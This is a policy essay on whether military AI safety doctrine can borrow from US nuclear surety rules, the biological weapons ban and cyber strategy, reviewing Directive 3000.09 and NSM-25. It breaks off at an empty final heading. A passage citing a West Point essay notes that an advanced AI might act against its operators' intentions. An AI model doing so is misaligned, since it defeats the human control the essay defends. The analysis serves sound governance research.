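# Can a national AI safety doctrine be written for military use? What nuclear doctrine offers as a model

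## What a safety doctrine is

Military doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces should operate. "Nuclear doctrine" usually has a wider meaning. It covers everything a state has decided about when it would use nuclear weapons, who may give the order, how crews keep a warhead from going off by mistake, and what the government has told its rivals about these decisions. States have worked on these rules since 1945. Their armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that pick their own targets and in software that advises commanders. It is an open question whether a government can write equally broad rules for AI.

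A safety doctrine is authoritative guidance on what a force may do with a dangerous technology, who decides, and how the force prevents accidents and misuse. The United States is a good case to study because it publishes many of its nuclear rules, at least in summary.

### Doctrine and the documents around it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* says that joint doctrine "presents fundamental principles that guide the employment of US military forces" towards a common objective. Since 2019 the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officers, have added that doctrine is official advice and that the commander's judgment comes first in every situation. Similarly, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* is authoritative, but its readers have to apply it with judgement.

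Doctrine in the strict sense is strong advice, so it is an odd place to put safety rules. A commander in the field should not be free to treat a rule against accidental nuclear explosions as one consideration among several. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020) states that doctrine normally gives commanders guidance to consider as they adjust their forces to events, but that subordinate nuclear commanders have "very little flexibility" in carrying out a plan. The manual has little on planning because planners above the level of any single service do the detailed work. Most of the binding nuclear rules are outside the doctrine publication.

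A safety doctrine sits alongside strategy, policy, law, directives and technical standards. Strategy matches aims to means, as in deterring Russia, China and North Korea all at once. Policy is a standing decision of government, such as allowing only the president to order nuclear use. Law binds the government itself. For example, the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* chapter provides for reports on any change to the strategy for using nuclear weapons. A directive or instruction is an order within a department that assigns duties to named offices. A technical standard is a requirement that an engineer can check. For example, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires that the chance of a new weapon detonating prematurely in normal conditions not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime.

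Officials do not always define their terms clearly. The main purpose of the nuclear arsenal is deterrence, which means persuading an adversary that an attack would do it more harm than good. Yet the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon update its guidance to define "nuclear deterrence" explicitly, so that military colleges could teach it better.

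### The layers of American nuclear guidance

An American nuclear war plan comes at the end of a chain of documents. In GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012), the auditors follow the chain from the president down to Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska that plans nuclear operations. A separate branch deals with surety, the US term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together. Its main public texts are the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) and the order from the Department of Energy, which designs and builds the warheads. (Some recent official texts call the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

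| Document | Who issues it | What it settles | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential guidance | The president | The role of nuclear weapons, possible adversaries, categories of target | Classified, with a public summary |
| Secretary's guidance | The secretary of defense | Policy for choosing targets, types of attack option, readiness of forces | Classified; GAO got briefings about it |
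| Chairman's guidance | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Limits on targeting, how much damage is enough, time to ready forces not on alert | Classified; GAO got briefings about it |
| War plan | Strategic Command | Which targets, which weapons, how to carry out each option | Classified; GAO got briefings about it |
| Surety instruction | The Department of Defense | Four surety standards and the duties of each office | Public |
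| Surety order | The Department of Energy | Design limits, safety reviews, features that control use | Public, except for a classified attachment |

Officials revise the upper layers of guidance slowly and at different times. When GAO reviewed them in 2012, the president's guidance dated from 2002, the secretary's from 2008 and the chairman's from 2004. The chairman's staff should have revised theirs after 2008, but they waited first for the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy and forces, and then for new presidential guidance. A later round began when the president issued guidance in April 2019. The Department of Defense (2021) expected to finish rewriting its own guidance and plans in 2022, after a new president had taken office.

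The Biden administration published the summary of its guidance in November 2024, days after the presidential election. Mount and Kristensen (2024) point out in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* that such timing gives officials little chance to see their guidance turned into plans. The next administration has started again with a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

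Administrations argue about whom to deter and with what, but the surety standards have been more stable. In the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon official, says that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department then updated them to account for digital threats, and the revision takes effect only once the armed services have rewritten their own rules to match. Administrations have mostly left alone the rule that a bomb in a plane crash must not produce a nuclear explosion, which gives some reason to hope that a safety doctrine for AI could outlast the government that writes it.

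### How warnings and orders travel

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, command posts, procedures and people through which leaders receive warning and give orders. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. Directing forces means carrying out a decision, while managing them is the daily work of training crews, maintaining weapons and keeping both in the right place. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority through NC3.

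When an infrared satellite picks up the heat of a rocket launch, staff compare the signal with other data and with intelligence, and confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, then judges whether an attack on North America is under way. That judgment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically a satellite and a radar, because a fault that causes a false reading in one is less likely to affect the other. The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs receive the assessment in an emergency conference. If the president decides to strike, the order passes through the Pentagon's command centre to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Command aircraft stand ready to take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

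Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has no clear boundary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear ones or could.

### Three aims under one word

"Safety" covers three aims: preventing accidents, preventing unauthorised use and preventing unintended war. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) refers to all three when it describes safeguards against "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch". Accidents include a fire that reaches a warhead, a crash or a lightning strike. Unauthorised use means that someone arms or fires the weapon without the right to do so. In a misinformed launch, someone with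 the proper authority gives a valid order based on false information.

The four surety standards deal with the first two dangers. A weapon involved in an accident must produce no nuclear yield. Nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon without proper orders. No weapon may be armed or launched inadvertently. Nobody may gain unauthorised access, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or launch of a weapon. A president who ordered a strike after a false alarm would breach none of these standards. Other systems and documents protect against that mistake: the paired sensors, the instruction to planners to reduce any pressure to launch while under attack, and the requirement that every plan for answering a limited attack include a concept for managing escalation.

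The aims also conflict. A lock that delays a thief can also delay an authorised crew, and the weapon has to work when the president orders it (the always/never problem). The Department of Defense therefore requires its offices to consider how any decision about safety, security or control affects the other two. The Department of Energy acknowledges that these aims have limits, because the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

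All three dangers have counterparts in military AI. An accident could be software mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. An intruder may tamper with the software, or a unit may use it somewhere its commander never approved. Even if everything works as designed, a rival government may misread the result. Ordinary testing helps least with this last danger, because the misreading happens in another country's headquarters.

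### The AI at issue

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides military AI by technique into classification models, analytic and predictive models, generative AI and autonomy. Dividing it by the job each system does is more useful for a doctrine, because the rules have to apply to decisions.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers such weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that help an enemy aim conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, their loss could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The AI would then raise the risk of nuclear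 war even though the nuclear command system itself involved no AI.

A decision-support system sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, is the standard American example. It uses computer vision to recognise objects in images. Shanahan worries that the output of such tools can influence nuclear decisions through one or two intermediate steps, and that the people making those decisions may not know AI helped produce the information in front of them.

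AI inside NC3 could do something as routine as predicting which missile part will fail next. A harder example is an AI that combines all the early-warning data and reports whether an attack is under way. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, causing a false alarm. A realistic tape contains the same sensor data a real attack would produce, so catching the error required someone who could look outside that data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI with only the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack.

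How far any state has gone in this direction is not public. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. The two statements are compatible only if "directly" and "formal" exclude the kind of use Cotton described. A doctrine on AI in NC3 would have to define both terms.

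### Why learned behaviour is different

Most computers in the nuclear forces run conventional programs, whose instructions people have written. An engineer can, at least in principle, trace how such a program gets from input to output. Nearly all recent AI instead uses machine learning. During training, the system adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture patterns in its data. During inference, it applies those parameters to new inputs. Whatever rules govern its behaviour are in the parameters, and people generally cannot work out readable rules by inspecting them.

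A language model, like those behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning system trained on an enormous body of text that produces text in response to requests. An AI agent, today usually built around a language model, carries out a task over many steps with little or no supervision. It can search files, run programs and act across networks.

This changes what it takes to forbid something. In a conventional program, a prohibition can be a line of code that an inspector can look for. With learned behaviour, developers train the system away from the forbidden outcome and test whether it still occurs, but the tests may not resemble the battlefield. Developers can still put ordinary programmed limits around a learned component, such as a lock on the firing circuit, so it matters a great deal which part of a weapon is learned. Safety doctrine consists largely of things a force must not do, and Shanahan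 expects that enforcing such prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them to particular tasks.

### Five matters to settle

A safety doctrine, whether for warheads or software, has to specify five things: what it covers, which outcomes it forbids, who decides, how the force ensures compliance, and what other states may expect. A text that leaves one of these open may still be useful policy, but it is an incomplete doctrine. The American nuclear documents together cover all five, though no single document covers them all.

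It is easy to define which warheads a safety doctrine covers, because officials can count them. The surety instruction applies to US and allied nuclear weapon systems and to US weapons in the department's custody. A list of equipment will not work for AI, because a language model that drafts memos in one office could rank targets in another. The forbidden nuclear outcomes are also concrete, such as a yield from an accident or a launch without orders. Only the president may order nuclear use, and the Department of Defense promises a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing that decision. Naming the person who decides may not be enough. If an automated chain ran from the sensors to a confident recommendation, a human would still be in the loop but would have only the machine's output on which to base the decision.

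The surety rules are most detailed on compliance. The department certifies people, procedures, equipment and software before any nuclear operation and keeps evaluating them afterwards. Two departments each judge the safety of the weapons, so neither has the only say. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* traces this arrangement to a 1983 memorandum. By contrast, a 2024 requirement holds that all nuclear plans must be consistent with the law of armed conflict, but Mount and Kristensen observe that the public summary does not explain what this demands or how anyone assesses it. Drafters of AI rules will find it much easier to write a requirement like that than to create a system of checks like the one for nuclear surety.

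What other states may expect is the most awkward of the five, because a rival can rely only on limits it has heard about and armed forces like to keep rivals guessing. The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in peacetime it keeps its missiles aimed at open ocean. Yet when Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, announced the current review in August 2026, he said it would stay out of public view (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). The law still requires a report on revised guidance before it takes effect, but Liang and Flatoff (2026) expect that the report may describe any change in muted terms. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, told reporters the same day that "ambiguity" about which American forces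 are in a region helps to deter.

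## When the nuclear comparison holds: biological weapons and cyber operations as tests

The case for modelling military AI rules on nuclear doctrine is an argument from analogy. Nuclear weapons are dangerous, but states wrote rules for them, and no one has used one in war since 1945. Military AI is dangerous too, so comparable rules should work for it. This conclusion follows only if the nuclear rules helped produce that record, and did so because of features that military AI shares. Luck may also explain part of the record, but its role is harder to examine than those features.

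### Six premises

Nuclear weapons were few, physically distinctive, made from scarce material, owned by states, used for one purpose and unmistakable when used. Each of these features supported a different part of the doctrine.

Nuclear weapons were few enough that a government could count them, assign a custodian to each and certify every crew. They were also physically distinctive, so a rival could check some promises about them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Large robotic warships are just as easy to count, but small drones are harder because Ukrainian factories alone make more than a million a year. Nothing on a drone's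 casing shows whether the software inside picks its own targets, and a decision-support system has no casing to inspect. A software update could also turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon overnight.

A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the scarcity of these materials gave governments a way to control who could build a bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that AI models, however, spread cheaply once developers release their weights (learned parameters). Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but controlling their supply is a partial substitute at best.

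The premise of state ownership holds up best. Private companies build most of the leading models, which complicates control over their design, but an armed force still decides what it fields and who may use it.

Nuclear technology was never quite single-purpose. A warhead has one use, but enriched uranium also fuels power stations. Historians at RWTH Aachen observe in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes over where peaceful use ended. States negotiated that line over decades, and physics did not determine it. Military AI is much further from having one purpose, because the same image-recognition software can sort satellite pictures of crops or tanks.

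A nuclear explosion over a city is unmistakable, and even a distant test left traces. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb on paper filters, and how some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. AI leaves no such traces, and the crater from an air strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

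| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cyber operations | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Yes | No, a small sample can be regrown | No, code copies freely | Only large vehicles |
| Physically distinctive | Yes | No, the equipment also makes vaccines | No | Vehicles yes, software no |
| Scarce material | Yes | Mostly no, many agents occur in nature | No | Partly, the most advanced chips |
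| Owned by states | Yes | Weapons yes, pathogens no | No | Mostly, once in service |
| One purpose | Warheads yes, materials no | No | No, the same access serves spying and sabotage | No |
| Unmistakable when used | Yes | No, an attack can resemble a natural outbreak | Often not | The strike is, the AI's part in it is not |

Biological weapons and cyber operations lack most of these features, and governments have tried to write doctrine for both.

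### Biological weapons: a promise without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon unilaterally renounced all US biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of existing stocks. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) explained that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics.

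Under the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the formerly top-secret order behind the speech, the United States would keep chemical weapons to deter others from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed, the same purposes that nuclear weapons serve. It would keep no biological weapons, even for retaliation. A government can renounce a weapon unilaterally when it doubts the weapon would be much use, and Nixon still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Few armed forces doubt that AI is useful, so the 1969 decision is a poor precedent for renouncing military AI in general, but a better one for renouncing narrow uses that commanders themselves distrust.

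The order also contained an exception that Nixon left out of the speech. American research would be defensive, but this did "not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents needed to work out a defence. The exception is hard to avoid, because nobody can test a vaccine against a weaponised germ without knowing something about the germ. But an outsider looking at a laboratory may therefore be unable to tell whether the work is meant for defence or attack.

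Britain proposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final wording with Washington. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It covers agents of any type or quantity that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of germs, it has not gone out of date as biology has advanced. But the convention provided no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

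The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, its leaders decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to start a second generation of weapons, using genetic engineering to make strains better suited to war than natural ones. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover, plus five military ones. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but later Russian officials have resumed denying it.

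American conduct may have made matters worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s to convince Moscow, falsely, that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Soviet archives remain closed, so nobody can say how much it mattered. Even after the United States had destroyed its stockpile and converted its facilities, it could not prove to Moscow that nothing was left. A government that promised to keep AI away from some military task would have the same difficulty, and it would have even less that it could destroy in public.

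Negotiations on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, and its members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022. An Italian ambassador said this broke "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events, a record of the treaty's meetings. A working group is now trying to agree on recommendations for a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left, on 7–11 December. States were still far apart on controls over the transfer of materials and technology, according to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

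### The rules on dangerous research in 2026

States have had more success governing their own laboratories, where they do not need a rival's consent. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. It defines the banned work by its results, whereas earlier American rules applied to a limited list of pathogens. An experiment falls under the ban if it is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

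A definition based on risk covers cases that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to judge each project. Under this policy, the lead researcher judges first, and must state in writing whether the project meets the definition before applying for funding. If it might, a committee at the researcher's institution helps assess the risks, and a single national board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project does not meet the definition. If work under way turns out to meet it, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

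Microbiologists objected that the definition was too broad. Their professional society told CIDRAP that the ban would hold back work on infectious disease and the money would be better spent on safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some scientists who favour tighter regulation are also unhappy, fearing that vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Agencies had until mid-November to publish detailed guidance. Work already on hold stays suspended until each agency finishes its guidance and review arrangements, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

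The policy covers only federally funded research. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding, but fourteen months later the new policy still left the question to a working group. It also doesn't cover most purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, until someone proposes to make one in a laboratory. That limit makes sense in biology because the danger becomes physical at a known step. Military software has a similar step, when a force connects it to a weapon, but a program that only recommends targets can do harm without ever being connected to one.

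Unlike a research agency, an armed force can give orders as well as withhold money, but it would still have to choose between a list and a definition. A list of forbidden AI systems would be out of date within months. A definition by effect, such as "software that materially shapes a decision to use force", would last longer, but the programme office that wants the system would probably be the first to decide whether the rule applied. The biological policy at least provides for someone else to check a decision that it does not apply.

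### Cyber operations: from threats to constant contact

American planners first approached cyber operations much as they had approached nuclear weapons, by hardening networks and threatening to punish serious attacks. A 2012 directive required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences.

U.S. threats of retaliation did little to stop the most damaging intrusions. Chinese hackers took the personnel records of about 21 million people from a federal agency in a breach disclosed in 2015, and Russian intelligence officers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016. Neither operation looked like an armed attack, so a threat of heavy retaliation was hard to believe, and sanctions and expulsions changed little. The United States also could not easily demonstrate its cyber weapons, because revealing one shows the target which vulnerability to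 fix. A missile test, by contrast, impresses a rival without making the missile less useful.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, argued in 2017 that deterrence was the wrong model for cyber operations. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when no attack occurs, but rivals on connected networks are constantly in contact and active, so a state that waits for an attack serious enough to punish gives up the initiative. Cyber Command, the headquarters for American military cyber operations, adopted this reasoning in April 2018 under the name "persistent engagement". That September, the Pentagon's cyber strategy told its forces to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity well short of armed conflict. A presidential memorandum that year allowed the secretary of defense to approve many operations that had previously required White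 House approval. Around the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that ran propaganda accounts. It has also sent teams to look for intruders on the networks of friendly governments that invited them.

Jason Healey of Columbia University doubted that rivals would regard American intrusions as defensive, and thought they might respond with bolder operations of their own. He wanted the government to say in advance how it would tell whether friction was rising or falling. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, pointed out that hackers often work through computers in third countries, so defending forward can mean operating inside an ally's network without permission. The record since then does not settle the argument. The more pessimistic critics feared a war between major powers, and no cyber operation has set one off. But American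 officials have since found Chinese intruders in the country's telephone, water and power networks, so continuous engagement has not kept the most capable rival out. Much of the evidence is classified, and nobody outside the government can say what would have happened under the old policy.

Later administrations kept the approach. The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy reaffirmed defending forward and conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve deter little on their own. The White House's March 2026 strategy makes shaping adversaries' behaviour its first aim and promises to use offensive as well as defensive operations.

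The 2018 change most relevant to AI doctrine was in who could authorize cyber operations. Nuclear rules reserve the decision for one person because any use would be momentous, whereas the cyber rules moved decisions to lower levels because there were many operations, most of them small, and a chance to act could vanish while officials met. Military AI creates the same pressure to delegate. A force that uses software to sort thousands of possible targets a day cannot send each choice to the president, and probably not to a general either. The resulting cyber doctrine is clear about what forces should do but, at least in public, much vaguer about what they must never do, which is what a safety doctrine most needs to make clear.

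### The case that the analogy misleads

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make a strong case against the comparison. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. AI has no such ingredient. A handful of companies dominate advanced chip production, but smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, and Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up. If slightly older, freely available models are good enough for autonomous systems, intelligence and logistics, restricting the best chips will not control the military uses that matter.

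They add that the value of a nuclear weapon is binary, because a state either has one or does not, and even a crude bomb changes how others treat it. AI is more like the combustion engine, since its value rises gradually with performance. A doctrine built around a single threshold would therefore depend on a moment that may never come. Designing an atomic agency for AI also takes time away from duller work on technical standards like those international civil aviation already has.

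Afina and Lewis (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, when an international agency for AI was a fashionable proposal. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recommends studying attempts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead of nuclear governance, and concentrating on norms of responsible behaviour. The two cases above suggest that those fields are more useful as warnings than as models. The Modern War Institute essay adds that an advanced AI system might itself act against its operators' intentions, a difficulty that none of those fields share. Nuclear security is mainly a matter of controlling people, through locks and chains of command.

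Another objection to modeling AI safety doctrine on nuclear doctrine is that nuclear rules can be slow and expensive because the weapons sit unused. A delay of some weeks in certifying a component usually harms nobody. But armed forces want to use AI systems daily and in large numbers, and to update them often. Checks designed for a few thousand warheads that nobody fires could make those systems useless, and commanders under pressure would find ways around the checks.

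### Borrowing parts of the doctrine

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many of them do not depend on a close likeness between the two technologies. Some borrow concepts. MAIM, for example, adapts mutual assured destruction to sabotage between AI rivals. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A country that leads in AI can learn from that failure whether or not AI resembles nuclear technology. Hatz also argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

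This is a fair but modest defence of studying nuclear history, because a vocabulary and a set of warnings do not add up to a doctrine. Fujimoto and Benz go further and make nuclear arms control their main reference for military AI, partly because it has the longest record of hostile great powers agreeing on limits they could check, and partly because AI researchers already understand its ideas. The record is a good reason, but the researchers' familiarity only supports explaining things in nuclear terms and has no bearing on whether the methods will work. Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements for which AI has no equivalent yet.

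The better reply to Horowitz and Kahn is that their argument concerns non-proliferation, the effort to keep a technology out of other people's hands, whereas a safety doctrine mostly governs what a state does with the technology it has. It is more useful to ask which of the six features each nuclear rule depends on. A treaty that caps warheads works only if inspectors can count them. A threat to retaliate works only if the victim can recognise an attack and trace it. The American practice of having two departments judge a weapon's safety separately requires only a government willing to let one office overrule another, so it could apply to targeting software as readily as to warheads.

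Other rules, such as the pairing of independent sensors in nuclear warning, would transfer only after some redesign. A force could require two independent sources before acting on a target proposed by software. A second model trained on the same images would not count as independent, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

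## National rules for military AI

No government has published rules for military AI that settle all five matters a safety doctrine must cover: scope, forbidden outcomes, who decides, compliance and what other states may expect. The United States has the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons, but its president has ordered them rewritten. Its public rules on AI and nuclear weapons cover less than they did in 2024. Britain has specified the most duties within its own defence ministry. China and Russia have mainly published negotiating positions for the United Nations, which reveal little about what their own forces must do.

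### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It began as a safety document. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that its aim was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to attacks the operator did not intend. The directive listed human error, lost communications, faulty code and enemy hacking among the possible causes. As a directive, it binds everyone in the department, much as the nuclear surety instruction does.

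The definitions depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this version operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship is therefore semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself for the last few miles. A drone that circles over an area and attacks whatever its software recognises as a radar is autonomous.

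The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most today because it leaves out decision-support systems. Software could rank a thousand buildings for attack without any review under the directive, as long as a person formally approved each strike and the bombs were ordinary.

An autonomous weapon must normally pass two senior reviews. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no fixed official definition. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions. The second review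 comes before the military fields the weapon, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. By then, the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, the military service must have training and procedures ready, and lawyers must have finished their review.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
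- operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming a radar.

The second exemption covers guns like the Phalanx, which American warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The exemptions reflect a sensible view of risk, since a gun that fires at missiles over open water is unlikely to kill a bystander. The directive does not ban weapons that find and attack people on their own, but they get no exemption and need the same approvals as any other autonomous weapon.

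The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive differs most from nuclear surety here, because under nuclear surety urgency does not justify fielding a warhead that might go off in a fire. Urgent need is also normal in war, when the pressure to field an untested weapon is greatest.

The 2023 revision changed the directive's form more than its substance. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, with new paragraphs on ethical principles, a flowchart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs review and a working group to guide them through the review. Lawfare welcomed it as a clearer guide to which systems need more scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called it an inadequate response to the legal and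 ethical problems these weapons raise. These judgments are compatible, because the revision could make the review process clearer without making it stricter. At its release, the Pentagon described the revision to Breaking Defense as "not a major policy change" and pointed out that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

The directive clearly defines which weapons it covers but does not address the software that advises commanders. It is weak on forbidden outcomes, since any autonomous weapon is permissible if the right officials approve it. It specifies who must approve a weapon, but not how much judgment the person using it must exercise. Compliance depends on officials who all answer to the same secretary, whereas two departments judge the safety of a nuclear warhead.

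Outsiders cannot tell how well the reviews work. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular system. A rival government would have no way of knowing whether a weapon had passed, failed or never entered the process.

Congress sees somewhat more than the public. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a 2024 law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation, lists a further provision that would require the secretary to report every waiver within 30 days, with its reason and expected duration and, if needed, a classified annex. Reporting waivers to legislators this quickly would make them harder to abuse,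 even if the public never learned of them.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The American promise to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions comes from one sentence of the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the crews who turn the keys to the officers who judge whether a satellite has detected a real launch. The promise leaves open which actions are critical.

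The administration turned that promise into an internal prohibition in October 2024. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) set out how military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, and an accompanying White House framework listed forbidden uses. Agencies could not use AI to remove the human from those critical nuclear actions, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. For a second category of "high-impact" uses, they had to assess the risks beforehand, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Their chief AI officers could waive some of these safeguards. Agencies also had to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses.

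That framework came closer to a doctrine than anything the United States had published on military AI. It explicitly prohibited some outcomes, covered software as well as weapons, and made particular officials responsible for compliance. Its weakness was its complete reliance on one president's memorandum.

Congress put a related rule into law two months later. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the way weapons function, the checks that an order really comes from the proper authority, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use. A president cannot rescind this by memorandum, but the section is a statement of policy with no penalty. It is also narrower than the 2022 sentence in that it protects the human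 role in executing a decision but does not mention the human role in informing one. An AI system could therefore give the president a false warning of incoming missiles without compromising any of the three safeguards.

### What the 2026 memorandum removed

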